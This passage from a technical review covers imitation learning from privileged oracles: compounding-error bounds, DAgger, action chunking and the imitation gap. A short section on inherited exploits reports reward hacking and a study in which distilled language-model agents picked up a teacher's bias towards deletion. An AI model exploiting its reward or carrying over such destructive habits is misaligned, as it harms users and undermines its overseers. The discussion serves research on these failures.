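The student's loss is the squared difference between the student's commands and the oracle's, plus the squared difference between the oracle's internal summary of the privileged facts and the student's estimate of it. This loss contains none of the first stage's reward terms, but the method still needs reward design, which Hu and colleagues did in that first stage.

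This reward is not unusually long. In *PTLD*, the reward for turning an object to a chosen orientation has 17 terms, and the humanoid robot in *VIRAL* needed 36. *PTLD* singles out a penalty for moving the fingers far from their starting pose, because without it they could curl into positions the hand could not recover from. Designers often discover they need such a term only after watching a policy go wrong.

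So imitation removes the reward from the student's training, but someone still has to design one if the oracle needs it. The game planner needs almost no reward design because the rules of the game already define winning, but most robot tasks have no rule that defines success.

### What the designer gains

A reward in a simulator can depend on quantities the robot could never measure, such as the exact angle of a nut. *Driving Beyond Privilege* (Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) describes rewards for simulated cars that use the exact position of the lane and the time left before a collision. This is not an advantage of imitation in itself, because the simulator can compute the same reward for a student that learns by trial and error from camera images.

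The main gain is that the oracle does its trial and error on an easier problem. An oracle that receives the object's position doesn't have to learn to see while learning to act. *PTLD* reports that its hand could not learn the reorientation task in simulation from its joint positions alone, but could when it also had the object's position. Training is also faster when the simulator doesn't have to render images, as in *VIRAL*.

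The objective is also easier to check. If the oracle misbehaves, the designer can change the reward and retrain only the oracle. A planner makes the check more direct because it involves no training that could have failed. If its plan is nearly optimal under the objective but still bad, the fault must lie in the objective or the simulator. Once the oracle is good enough, the designer can use it to train several students with different sensors.

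However, making the search easier may also make exploits easier to find. In Pan and colleagues' pandemic simulation, giving the agent more accurate infection data slightly lowered the true reward. An oracle with perfect information about a simulator is well placed to exploit the simulator's errors.

### Do students inherit exploits?

In theory, the student should inherit the oracle's exploits, because the bound on the difference between student and oracle applies to exploits as much as to good behaviour. If the oracle exploits its reward in 40 per cent of episodes and the total variation distance d is 0.05, the student does the same in at least 35 per cent.

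A student might not learn an exploit from the oracle if the exploit depends on something the student cannot sense. *TAME-Nav* (2026) cites recent studies in which oracles that relied too heavily on privileged information developed behaviour that was hard to imitate. But a student that partly copies an exploit is not necessarily safer, since it may fail at both the exploit and the real task. The student can also learn an exploit that relies on faulty simulated physics, which then fails on the real robot.

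A brief search found no experiment that gives a robot oracle a known exploit and then measures how much of it a student copies, but there is evidence that students copy other habits. In *Combining Learning-based Locomotion Policy with Model-based Manipulation for Legged Mobile Manipulators* (2022), the oracle for a four-legged robot settled on a trot, and the student trotted too. Trotting is harmless, but the student would copy a bad gait in the same way.

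The closest test of whether a student inherits a harmful habit comes from language-model agents. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students of a model biased towards deletion chose to delete in 35.5 per cent of cases on average, compared with 1.2 per cent without that training. The rate ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 per cent across training runs, so it is hard to predict how much of the habit a student will inherit. A student can also become worse than its oracle. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes a teacher model that gave high scores to rare, overlong and repetitive answers, which its student then produced more and more often.

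Khanzada and Kwon tried to keep a student from inheriting its teacher's reward design in simulated driving. They trained the teacher on detailed rewards. The student learned the teacher's model of how the road scene changes but did not copy its actions. It then learned its own policy from a simple reward for completing the task. On unfamiliar routes, the student succeeded about 23 per cent more often than the teacher at following lanes and up to 27 times as often at overtaking. The 27-fold difference implies that the teacher succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time in that overtaking test.

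This shows that a teacher can do well on a detailed reward and still be a poor one to copy. The teacher may have found an exploit, or it may have overfitted to the training routes. Training the student on its own reward also brings back the trial and error that imitation is meant to avoid, though with a much simpler objective.

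## How is the student trained, and how fast do its mistakes grow?

Once a good oracle exists, training the student is ordinary supervised learning, and the main decision is which situations to train it on. The oracle's own episodes are the easiest data to collect, but a student that almost always matches the oracle on them can still do badly when it acts on its own.

### Behaviour cloning

Behaviour cloning trains the student only on the oracle's episodes. Given n episodes of T steps, training searches for the policy π that minimises the average loss

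(1 / nT) Σ ℓ( π(o), a )

where the sum runs over all nT steps, o is what the student would have observed at a step, and a is what the oracle did. When there are only a few possible actions, the simplest loss ℓ is 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one. If the student gives a probability for each action, the usual choice is the logarithmic loss, log(1 / π(a | o)), which is large when the student gave the oracle's action a low probability. For continuous commands, such as the joint positions of a robot, it is often the squared difference.

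Engineers train image classifiers the same way, but when a classifier mislabels a photograph, the next one still comes from the same collection. When a student steers slightly wrong, its next image comes from a slightly different place on the road, which the training data may not cover.

### From one mistake to T²ε

Ross and colleagues start from a bound that Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010. Suppose each step costs between 0 and 1, and let J be the expected total cost of an episode, so that lower is better. Let ε be the student's error rate on the oracle's episodes. Then

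J(student) ≤ J(oracle) + T²ε

For an oracle that always acts the same way in the same situation, we can derive this from the first mistake in an episode. Until that mistake, the student has done exactly what the oracle would have done, so it is in a situation the oracle could have reached, and the error rate from training still applies. If εₜ is the error rate at step t, the chance that the first mistake comes at step t is at most εₜ. After it there is no guarantee at all. The student may be somewhere it never trained on, and it could lose 1 at each of the T − t + 1 steps from there to the end. Adding up the possibilities gives

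expected extra cost ≤ Σₜ εₜ · (T − t + 1)

Suppose an episode has T = 100 steps and the student's average error rate is ε = 0.001. If the error rate is the same at every step, the sum is 0.001 × (100 + 99 + … + 1) = 5.05. If the student instead makes all its errors at the first step, with ε₁ = 0.1, the average is still 0.001 but the sum is 0.1 × 100 = 10, which equals the bound T²ε. Doubling the episode length at the same ε quadruples the bound.

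In this example, with a constant error rate of 0.001, the student completes all 100 steps without a mistake about 90 per cent of the time, and the expected cost comes from the other 10 per cent of episodes. The probability of at least one mistake is at most Tε = 0.1, and the total variation distance d between the student's episodes and the oracle's can't exceed that probability. The earlier bound T · d therefore gives 100 × 0.1, which is the same 10.

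A student's mistakes can actually grow with the square of the horizon. Ross and colleagues cite an example from sequence prediction whose formula fits a program that copies a bit along a line of T places. At each place the program reads the previous bit and copies it, but flips it with probability ε. In training the previous bit is always correct, so the program's error rate is ε. In use the program reads the bit it wrote last, so one flip makes every later bit wrong until another flip corrects it. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the program makes 4.7 mistakes on average, compared with 0.1 if its errors were independent.

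### DAgger

The bound is bad because the error rate applies only to the oracle's situations. DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, trains the student on the situations the student itself reaches. With π* for the oracle and π̂ᵢ for the student in round i, the algorithm of Ross and colleagues goes as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any student π̂₁.
2. In round i, let the oracle choose each action with probability βᵢ and the current student with probability 1 − βᵢ.
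3. Run this mixture for some episodes of T steps.
4. Ask the oracle what it would do in every situation visited, whoever was acting.
5. Add these pairs of situation and action to D.
6. Train a new student, π̂ᵢ₊₁, on the whole of D.
7. After N rounds, return the student that does best in validation.

The first round normally uses β₁ = 1, which makes it plain behaviour cloning. After that, β can drop straight to zero or shrink gradually, for example by half each round. The theory only requires the average of β over the rounds to go to zero.

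Training on all the data, rather than only the latest, keeps the student from forgetting one set of situations while it learns another. It also makes the proof possible. Each round is a new prediction problem, because a new student visits new situations. If the loss curves upward enough everywhere (strong convexity), choosing the policy that does best on all the earlier problems combined in each round gives an average loss close to that of the best single policy in hindsight. At least one of the N students must then have a low error rate on situations it reached itself.

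The bound for such a student is

J(student) ≤ J(oracle) + uTε

where ε is now the error rate on the student's own episodes. The number u measures recoverability. It is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the oracle takes over immediately afterwards.

The proof compares episodes in which the student acts first and the oracle finishes. Moving the handover one step later gives the student one decision that the oracle would have made. This changes the cost only if the two disagree, and then raises it by at most u, because the oracle controls everything that follows. Moving the handover from the start of the episode to the end takes T such changes, and the average chance of a disagreement is the student's own error rate, ε, so the student's total cost exceeds the oracle's by at most uTε.

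With T = 100, ε = 0.001 and u = 5, DAgger's bound is 0.5, compared with 10 for cloning. A u of 5 might describe a car that drifts towards the edge of its lane, if the oracle needs five bad steps to bring it back. If the car can go over a cliff, one action can ruin the rest of the episode. Then u is close to T, and DAgger's bound is no better than cloning's.

The two values of ε are also measured on different episodes. A student usually reaches an error rate of 0.001 more easily on the oracle's tidy episodes than on its own, so comparing 0.5 with 10 somewhat overstates DAgger's advantage. The full guarantee for DAgger adds a constant and requires a number of rounds roughly proportional to uT, or to u²T² if each round has only a few episodes. In practice, far fewer rounds can be enough.

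### The racing and Mario experiments

Ross and colleagues used only 20 rounds in their tests. In Super Tux Kart, a three-dimensional racing game, the student used a linear formula to steer five times a second based on a 25-by-19-pixel image. A human player supplied the correct joystick position for each image. The track floats in space, so a badly steered kart falls off, and the game returns it to the middle of the track. Each round added one lap of training data, or about 1,000 images.

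More human laps did not improve behaviour cloning, because they were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries. DAgger's student almost never fell after 5 rounds and never fell after 15. SMILe, an older method, also trains on the learner's situations but ends with a random mixture of all its policies. Its student still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds.

In Super Mario Bros., the oracle was a planner that labelled 5,000 situations per round. The student received 27,152 yes-or-no features, mostly about the cells around Mario in the last four images, and decided separately whether to press each of four buttons. A full stage was about 4,200 to 4,300 units long. DAgger's student travelled 2,980 units on average when the oracle acted only in the first round, and 3,030 when the oracle's share of the actions halved each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that early students were often stuck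 against the same obstacle, and that an occasional action from the oracle freed Mario and produced more varied data. Learning was much slower when the oracle's share fell by only a tenth each round. Plain cloning levelled off at a shorter distance.

DAgger mattered less in a third test, where the student read handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess for the previous letter as a clue. It got 82 per cent of letters right without that clue, 83.6 per cent when training always supplied the correct previous letter, and 85.5 per cent with DAgger. An earlier mistake corrupts only a small part of the input in this task, because the image of the next letter doesn't depend on the student's guess.

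### The price of DAgger

DAgger needs an oracle that can give the right action in any state the student visits, including states no competent agent would reach. Planners can do this more reliably than trained policies. People can find it hard, because labelling a video of someone else's driving is different from driving.

The student also has to act while it is still bad at the task. In a simulator this takes only computing time, but on a road it could kill someone. Even in simulation, bad early students can waste data, as Mario did when he was stuck against an obstacle. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) found that on a simulated humanoid task, DAgger could do worse than a simpler way of varying the oracle's data, partly because the early students acted poorly.

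For privileged oracles in simulators, such as the one Xue and colleagues used for their humanoid, both drawbacks are usually minor. In other settings, they are a good reason to ask whether cloning is as bad as T²ε suggests.

### When cloning does not suffer from the horizon

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it often isn't. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss, for a deterministic oracle, meaning one that always takes the same action in the same situation. They assumed that the family of policies Π available to the student includes the oracle's policy, a condition called realizability. If the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and R, then with probability at least 1 − δ

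J(oracle) − J(student) ≤ 8R · log( 2|Π| / δ ) / n

where J is now the expected return, so higher is better, and |Π| is the number of policies in the family. The horizon T does not appear. For example, with a million possible policies, 10,000 episodes, δ = 0.05 and R = 1, the student loses at most 0.014, whether an episode has 100 steps or 10,000.

The logarithmic losses over one episode add up to the logarithm of 1 over the probability that the student would choose the oracle's whole sequence of actions, so minimising them selects the student that makes the recorded episodes most probable as wholes. The chance that the student departs from the oracle anywhere in an episode then falls in proportion to log|Π| / n, with no factor of T. The older analysis had that factor because it used the data to estimate an error rate per step, then multiplied by the number of steps. The chance of a departure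 is the same whether the student or the oracle is acting, because their episodes are identical up to the first disagreement, so errors are not amplified further when the student acts.

This is consistent with the T²ε bound, which limits how bad the result can be for a given error rate per step. Foster and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a better guarantee is possible with enough data.

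If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = T and the loss can still grow in proportion to T, though no longer to T². The result also assumes that the student uses the same network at every step. With a separate policy for each step, log|Π| grows with T, so the loss can again grow with T². DAgger then does have a proven advantage if the oracle can recover from mistakes with little lost reward. For an oracle that acts partly at random, the loss falls only in proportion to 1/√n, and if every step can earn a reward, the number of episodes needed again grows with T² in the worst case.

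Foster and colleagues also proved that, under realizability, no method of querying the oracle improves on cloning for every family of policies, even when u is 1. Queries can still help in particular cases, such as a two-step task they describe in which the oracle's first action follows a complicated random rule but the right second action is simple. A cloned student has to learn the complicated rule, while a student trained with DAgger can learn to correct a bad first action.

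In experiments by Foster and colleagues, the gap between the student's reward and the oracle's did not grow with the horizon for a simulated walking figure or for the Atari game Beamrider, with rewards rescaled so that longer episodes did not earn more. The gap did grow in a task of closing brackets in the right order, which they attribute to longer strings of brackets requiring a more complicated oracle policy. In every experiment, the student had the same kind of network as the oracle, so it could represent the oracle's policy exactly.

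### Continuous actions and exponential growth

This theory leaves out a difficulty that arises with robots. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) studies oracles whose situations and actions are lists of real numbers, in systems chosen to look easy to control. The oracle is smooth and deterministic, and the system is exponentially stable both when the oracle controls it and when nobody does. Exponential stability means that the effect of any push shrinks by at least a fixed proportion at each step, after at most a limited initial rise.

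Even here, there are tasks in which any smooth, deterministic student provably has an error in use, over T steps, of at least about 1.05ᵀ times the best achievable training error, up to a ceiling. That factor is about 130 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200. If the system is unstable without control, the factor can be 2ᵀ, and no method that learns only from the oracle's episodes can avoid it, however complicated the student.

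A simplified version with a single number x shows how this happens. The oracle keeps x at 0, so the demonstrations never show what to do at any other value. At each step, the system multiplies x by a fixed number, either 1.1 or −1.1, and adds the student's action. The student doesn't know which number the system uses. If the student's action varies smoothly with x, it is approximately kx near zero for some number k, so each step multiplies the error by k + 1.1 in one system and k − 1.1 in the other. Whatever k is, one of these factors is at least 1.1 in absolute value. An initial error of 0.001 can then exceed 0.1 after 50 steps and 13 after 100.

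This toy system is unstable by itself. The stable version has two linked quantities, and in one of the two possible systems, the link keeps the first quantity under control. The demonstrations show how the oracle responds to the second quantity, and copying that response cancels the link. The student then has the same problem with the first quantity as before. Doing nothing would have been safe, but it would not have imitated the oracle. In a simulation of this system, random commands eventually did better than every learned policy.

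The theorem concerns the worst case, so a robot's errors need not grow rapidly. Foster and colleagues' walking figure also had continuous actions, and its student did no worse when episodes were longer.

The two theories differ mainly in how they define a small training error. Foster and colleagues require the student to match the oracle exactly with high probability, which is possible when the actions are discrete, such as words or buttons. With continuous commands, Simchowitz and colleagues show that a student can learn a smooth function to within 1/n on average and still have no chance of matching it exactly, so the exact-match standard counts it as wrong at every step. Rounding the commands makes exact matches possible again, but the rounding errors can grow exponentially.

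| Setting | Whose situations? | Extra cost as T grows |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate ε, nothing else assumed | the oracle's | up to T²ε |
| Error rate ε, one mistake costs at most u | the student's | up to uTε |
| Student can represent a deterministic oracle and match it exactly | the oracle's | no growth if the total reward is limited |
| Continuous actions, stable system, smooth deterministic student | the oracle's | 1.05ᵀ or more in the worst case |
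| Continuous actions, unstable system, any student | the oracle's | 2ᵀ in the worst case |

### Predicting several actions at once

Many robot students now predict a short sequence of actions and carry it out before observing again, which is called action chunking. Zhang and colleagues proved that in a stable system, long enough chunks prevent the student's error from growing exponentially. Its squared error over the whole episode is then at most a constant, independent of T, times its squared error on the oracle's data.

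Chunking works because the student's own reactions make errors grow, while errors fade if the system is left alone. For example, if an error shrinks by 20 per cent a step without interference, about 17 per cent of it remains after a chunk of eight actions, when the student next looks and reacts. The chunks needn't be very long, but the student has to carry them out without correcting itself, so predicting eight actions and then using only the first does not help.

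The method depends on the system being stable between observations. Robot arms are often stable in this way because a fast low-level controller moves the joints to whatever position the student outputs. An unstable system, such as a robot balancing on one leg, can fall over in the middle of a chunk.

*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) suggests that the benefits of chunking are more limited. It shows that, for deterministic, smooth systems in general, chunks of k actions reduce the possible growth of mistakes over T steps from 2^T to about (k + 1)^(T/k). For 40 steps and chunks of eight, this is a reduction from about a trillion to 59,049, but the growth is still exponential. A student that chooses one action at a time from an older observation gets exactly the same reduction, so the benefit, at least in this theory, comes from reacting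 late rather than from planning ahead.

*Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) tested how much of chunking's success in practice comes from limiting compounding error. More data and similar remedies changed the best chunk length only modestly. The best length depended much more on whether the demonstrator's actions depended only on the current state or also on the past. Compounding error had a large effect only with the smallest dataset, 100 demonstrations, where carrying out four actions at a time worked best.

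Students that act partly at random can also avoid the exponential bound. In the one-number example, a student could toss a coin to decide whether to add 1.1x or −1.1x. Half the time this cancels the error, which then stays at zero. Simchowitz and colleagues suggest this may be why diffusion policies, which generate commands by random sampling, did better than an ordinary network in their simulation, even though the oracle had only one way of doing the task.

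### Adding noise to the oracle's episodes

Unstable systems need different training data. Zhang and colleagues analysed a simple method for producing it. In some episodes, the program adds a small random disturbance to each of the oracle's actions as the robot carries it out, but records the oracle's original action. The disturbance pushes the robot off course, and the oracle's next actions show how to return.

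If the program recorded the disturbed actions, the student would also learn the noise. If all the episodes were noisy, they would drift away from the oracle's normal course in any system that responds unevenly to pushes. The student could then fit the data perfectly and still have an error that depends on the size of the noise.

Zhang and colleagues proved that this method keeps the student's errors from growing exponentially when the system is smooth and the oracle keeps the system stable. The random pushes don't have to cover every direction, because the system amplifies them most in the directions where it would amplify the student's errors. All the data can be collected in a single round, without the student acting. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the method with enough noise worked about as well as methods that return to the oracle repeatedly.

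This suits a privileged oracle, since a planner or trained policy can label a disturbed situation as easily as any other. But the noise only produces situations near the oracle's course. A student that makes large mistakes, perhaps because it lacks the oracle's information, may end up far from any of these situations.

### Why a low training loss can mislead

These results imply that the training loss alone doesn't show how well a student will act. In one of Simchowitz and colleagues' simulations, the loss on held-out demonstrations kept falling during training while the student's performance in use got worse. Seo (2026), in *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control*, finds a related problem in the low-level controllers of robot arms, which pull each joint towards the requested position with a certain stiffness and damp its motion. The same prediction errors can cause larger position errors when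 the controller is stiff and lightly damped than when it is soft and heavily damped. Choosing the controller settings by the student's prediction loss can therefore select the wrong ones.

### An oracle that makes occasional mistakes

Foster and colleagues' result does not explain why, in practice, DAgger and its relatives often beat cloning even when the student could represent the oracle. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains this by assuming that the oracle is noisy. At each step the oracle takes the right action with probability 1 − η and otherwise draws its action from a noise distribution. The student's goal is to learn to do as well as the oracle would without the noise.

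With only recorded episodes, the number required grows as (1 − η) to the power −(T + 2), even if the student knows what the noise looks like. At η = 0.05, this factor is about 190 for T = 100 and about 32,000 for T = 200. Roughly, this is because the student needs episodes that have gone well until step 100 to learn the right action there, and only 0.6 per cent of episodes get through 100 steps without noise. A student that acts for itself doesn't have to add the noise, so it can regularly reach those late situations and ask the oracle what to do. The number of rounds it needs grows only with T².

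Sriraman and colleagues tested this on a program that had to add 31 numbers, keeping only the remainder after division by 7, with an oracle that was wrong up to a fifth of the time. Querying the oracle on the student's own attempts did far better than cloning when the oracle was noisy, and about as well when it was not. Their explanation applies only to random errors, because an oracle with a consistent fault gives the same wrong label every time, and asking again won't reveal the fault.

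### The assumption that a privileged oracle breaks

The best guarantee for cloning assumes that the student can represent the oracle, which it usually can't when the oracle has privileged information. If the oracle turns left or right because of something the student never observes, no function of the student's observations gives the right action every time, so a larger network doesn't help. Sriraman and colleagues note that this assumption can fail in robotics and driving when the oracle and the student observe different things.

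Foster and colleagues work out part of the consequence. Let ε₀ be the error rate of the best student in the family. For cloning that simply counts errors, the bound becomes, up to a constant,

R · T · ( log( |Π| / δ ) / n + ε₀ )

More episodes reduce only the first term in the brackets. With T = R = 100 and ε₀ = 0.001, the second term contributes 10. This is the T²ε of the original bound, but more data can no longer reduce it.

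The logarithmic loss has the same weakness. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) list privileged information among the reasons a student may be unable to represent its oracle. They measure the gap between student and oracle by the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how much two distributions of episodes differ. In some problems the best available student has a gap of at most ε², but the student with the lowest logarithmic loss has a gap of about ε²T. They also prove that the gap can grow in proportion to T under any training objective that adds up a separate loss for each step, including the objectives of methods that query the oracle as DAgger does. Another kind of estimator avoids this growth in principle but takes an impractical amount of computation.

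DAgger's bound still holds for a privileged oracle, but its ε can no longer be close to zero. Suppose each 100-step episode contains one fork where the oracle's input shows the correct branch and the student has to guess. Even if the student is perfect everywhere else, it is wrong half the time at the fork, so ε is 0.005. The cloning bound is then 50, and DAgger's bound with u = 5 is 2.5. However, u describes how well the oracle recovers from a mistake, using information the student lacks. A student that can't detect that it took the wrong branch will keep making mistakes there, and each one raises ε.

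## What does the student learn when the oracle acts on facts it cannot see?

At a fork where only the oracle can see the correct branch, the student will sometimes choose the wrong one, however long it trains. It learns the average of what the oracle does in all the situations that look the same to the student. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) calls the resulting difference between the two policies the imitation gap.

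### Why the student learns an average

Suppose the student observes o, and several hidden states are consistent with it. Let w(s) be the share of state s among the training situations in which the student observes o, and let π*(a | s) be the probability that the oracle takes action a in state s. The student can't tell these situations apart, so it must use the same probabilities q(a) in all of them. With the logarithmic loss, its average loss there is

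Σₛ w(s) Σₐ π*(a | s) · log( 1 / q(a) )

Since q(a) doesn't depend on s, we can add up over the states first:

Σₐ m(a) · log( 1 / q(a) ), where m(a) = Σₛ w(s) π*(a | s)

Here m(a) is the oracle's average probability of taking action a. If q = m, the loss is Σₐ m(a) log( 1 / m(a) ). Any other q adds Σₐ m(a) log( m(a) / q(a) ), the Kullback–Leibler divergence between m and q, which is positive whenever q differs from m. The student therefore minimizes its loss by taking each action with the oracle's average probability. Weihs and colleagues prove this for any student flexible enough to represent every policy that depends only on its observations. More data and a larger network bring such a student closer to m, which may be far from what the oracle does in any single state.

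A student trained with squared loss also learns an average, but of the commands themselves. Suppose the oracle steers 30 degrees left around a tree when a hidden goal is on the left, and 30 degrees right when it is on the right. If both cases are equally common, the student minimizes its loss by steering at zero degrees, straight into the tree.

The weights w(s) depend on who acts during training, so behaviour cloning and DAgger can lead to different averages, but neither prevents the averaging. Memory reduces the averaging because fewer hidden states are consistent with a longer record of observations. If the oracle never takes some action in any of the matching states, then m(a) = 0 and the student learns never to take it either.

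### Poisoned Doors

Weihs and colleagues designed a small problem in which the average is a bad policy. An agent faces four doors. The first always gives a reward of 1, but it opens only with a ten-symbol code, which is the same in every episode. The other three open without a code. One of them gives a reward of 2 and the other two give −2, and their order is random in each episode.

The oracle knows which door pays 2 and opens it every time. The student sees the same four doors in every episode, so it learns to open each of the three free doors a third of the time. Its expected reward is

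(2 − 2 − 2) / 3 = −2/3

The student's best policy is to learn the code and always open the first door, which earns a reward of 1. The copying student would not do better by always choosing its most probable action, because each free door is worth −2/3 on average. With N doors, its expected reward is −2(N − 3)/(N − 1), which falls as N grows and is about −1.56 for ten doors.

In the experiment, students trained purely by imitation scored between −0.62 and −0.59. Whether the oracle, the student or a mixture of the two acted during training made almost no difference. These figures estimate the best result from ten random choices of training settings, which may be why they are slightly above −0.67.

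Reinforcement learning alone scored 0, the reward for entering a wrong code. The code has ten places with three possible symbols in each, which gives 59,049 possibilities, and trial and error did not find the right one. Imitation followed by reinforcement learning did worse, scoring between −0.5 and −0.17. A student that starts by copying the oracle learns to avoid the first door, and it must unlearn this before it can start guessing the code.

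### Copying the oracle's values

One reason for the bad result is that the imitation loss ignores how serious a mistake is. Ross and Bagnell (2014), in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*, give the example of learning to drive near a cliff. Once the car has gone over the edge, the oracle always steers straight, which is easy to predict, so DAgger may favour a student that drives off the cliff at once.

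Their alternative, AggreVaTe (short for "Aggregate Values to Imitate"), teaches the student to predict the total cost of each action if the oracle takes over afterwards. Like DAgger, it trains in rounds on all the data collected so far. The student then picks the action with the lowest expected cost. Choudhury and colleagues trained their map-exploring robot this way when its travel was limited, but it learned to predict coverage gained instead of cost.

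Copying values prevents reckless gambles but creates a different problem. An example can be built on the Tiger-Treasure problem, which *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues, 2024) adapts from an older puzzle. One door hides treasure, with a reward of 10, and the other hides a tiger, with a reward of −100. Both arrangements are equally likely. The student can look to find out where the tiger is, which gives a reward of −1. Suppose the student can also take a safe exit, which gives 5 and ends the episode, or wait, which gives −0.5 and reveals nothing.

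The oracle knows where the treasure is and opens that door immediately, earning 10. A student that copies its actions opens each door half the time and expects

½ · 10 + ½ · (−100) = −45

A student that instead copies values learns how much the oracle would earn, on average, if it took over after each possible first action. The table compares this average with what the student can expect if it continues as well as its own information allows.

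| First action | Oracle's value, treasure on the left | Oracle's value, treasure on the right | Average | Real value for the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open left door | 10 | −100 | −45 | −45 |
| Open right door | −100 | 10 | −45 | −45 |
| Take safe exit | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Look | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Wait | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8.5 |

The student now avoids the doors, but it waits instead of looking. The oracle opens the correct door afterwards in either case, so looking seems to waste an extra 0.5. Waiting gives the student no new information, so it waits again. If an episode has ten steps and the student can count them, it waits nine times, takes the safe exit at the last step and gets 5 − 9 · 0.5 = 0.5. Leaving at once would have earned it 5. The best student looks first, opens the correct door and gets 9.

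If waiting were impossible, the value-copying student would look, but only because looking would then put off the decision at the smallest loss of reward. It would assign the same value of 9 to a look that revealed nothing.

### The assumption behind copied values

The averages in the table follow a general rule. A student that learns to predict the oracle's values with the squared loss will predict their mean over the hidden states that are consistent with its observations. If b is the belief and Q*(s, a) is the oracle's value for action a in state s, the student picks the action with the highest

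Q(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) · Q*(s, a)

Choudhury and colleagues call a policy that follows this rule a "hallucinating oracle", and they proved that copying a clairvoyant oracle's values amounts to imitating a hallucinating oracle. *Leveraging Experience in Lazy Search* (2021) notes that this is the same as QMDP, a shortcut from the 1990s that solves a partially observed problem as if the state were visible.

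*Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) explains that QMDP assumes the uncertainty will "magically disappear after the next action". Under that assumption, there is never a reason to give up reward to gain information. Copying values does have one advantage over running QMDP directly, which requires the belief at every step and is impractical when the hidden state is a whole map. As Choudhury and colleagues note, a trained student gets the same behaviour without computing the belief.

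AggreVaTe guarantees that, after enough rounds, the student's total cost exceeds the oracle's by at most Tε, where ε is the average extra cost per step of the best available student's choices if the oracle takes over after each one. With a privileged oracle, ε may be impossible to reduce to zero. In the ten-step example, each wait is 0.5 worse than the oracle's best action and the final exit is 5 worse. These add up to 9.5, the difference between the oracle's 10 and the student's 0.5.

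Ross and Bagnell acknowledge that the oracle's values can be too optimistic for the student. They describe a choice between a short road along a narrow ledge and a longer, safer one. The oracle drives the short road easily, so it gives that road the better value. If no policy available to the student can stay on the ledge, AggreVaTe may still send the student there, even though the student could have managed the longer road. Here the student may lack skill as well as information, but the error is the same as in the waiting example, because the values describe what happens when the oracle acts next, and in use the student acts instead.

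### How much further the oracle sees

Weihs and colleagues also used a task called Lighthouse to study what happens as the oracle's advantage over the student grows. In the simplest version, the agent starts in the middle of a corridor and the goal is at one end. The oracle can see the goal and walks straight to it. The student sees only a few cells in each direction, so until it can see an end, the goal is equally likely to be on its left or right. If nothing else in the training data reveals the side, a student that copies the oracle steps left or right at random.

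Suppose each end is 10 cells from the start and the student sees one cell ahead. A sensible student picks a direction and sees an end after 9 steps. It is then either 1 or 19 steps from the goal, so it takes 19 steps in total on average. The copying student walks at random, and the time a random walk takes grows with the square of the distance, so it takes 81 steps on average to see an end and 91 to reach the goal.

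Weihs and colleagues placed the goal in a random corner of a square grid. They separately varied how many cells the student and the oracle could see in each direction, from 1 to 15. Each oracle followed the best policy for its own range of sight. They trained 25 students for every combination and ran each student for 200 episodes.

When the student and oracle saw equally far, the student's episodes were nearly as short as possible for that range. If the oracle saw even slightly farther than the student, the episodes became much longer. But the largest gaps in range did not always produce the worst students. Weihs and colleagues suggest that this is because the training situations changed with the student's policy.

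Some of the damage may have come from ordinary training difficulties. In a separate count, where student and oracle saw equally far, only 52 to 72 per cent of the students that saw 3 to 9 cells came within 5 per cent of the best possible result in 300,000 training steps. The experiment is therefore less reliable as a measure of the effect's size than as evidence that a more privileged oracle can be a worse teacher.

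In a maze experiment by the same researchers, the oracle omits one action the student needs. The student had to cross a 25-by-25 grid with ten walls. With the lights on, behaviour cloning scored 0.96 out of a possible 1. In another version, the grid was dark until the student pressed a switch, after which the lights stayed on. The oracle gave the same directions in the dark, so the oracle never pressed the switch, and behaviour cloning's score fell to 0.11. Reinforcement learning scored 0.09 with the lights on and 0.05 in the dark version. A method that combined the two scored 0.45 in the dark version, so the student was able to learn a better policy.

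### A driving benchmark

These small tasks are designed to exaggerate the problem. *IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark that tests for the same effect in realistic traffic. A simulated car learns from recordings of human drivers in American cities. The drivers could see the whole scene, but the researchers restricted the car's view.

They expected the car to fail like a driver in fog who copies someone driving in clear weather. The driver in fog would keep the same speed despite seeing obstacles much later. The right response is to slow down, but the clear-weather driver never demonstrates it.

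The training set had 152,808 scenarios and the test set had 44,097 different ones, each about nine seconds long. One set of cars learned only by behaviour cloning. Another also received a small amount of reinforcement learning, with a penalty for each moment spent in a collision or off the road. The table gives the percentage of test scenarios in which each event happened at least once.

| What the car sees | Collision: copying only | Collision: with penalties | Off road: copying only | Off road: with penalties |
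|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full recorded scene | 22.24 | 21.17 | 7.78 | 6.69 |
| Full scene, own position blurred by about 3 m | 22.26 | 20.94 | 8.73 | 7.25 |
| Other vehicles hidden 70% of the time | 23.00 | 21.70 | 7.96 | 6.85 |
| Circle of 6 m | 23.47 | 22.73 | 5.73 | 4.49 |
| Circle of 4 m | 24.30 | 24.25 | 7.18 | 4.28 |
| 120-degree cone of 4 m | 25.16 | 24.65 | 8.34 | 7.00 |

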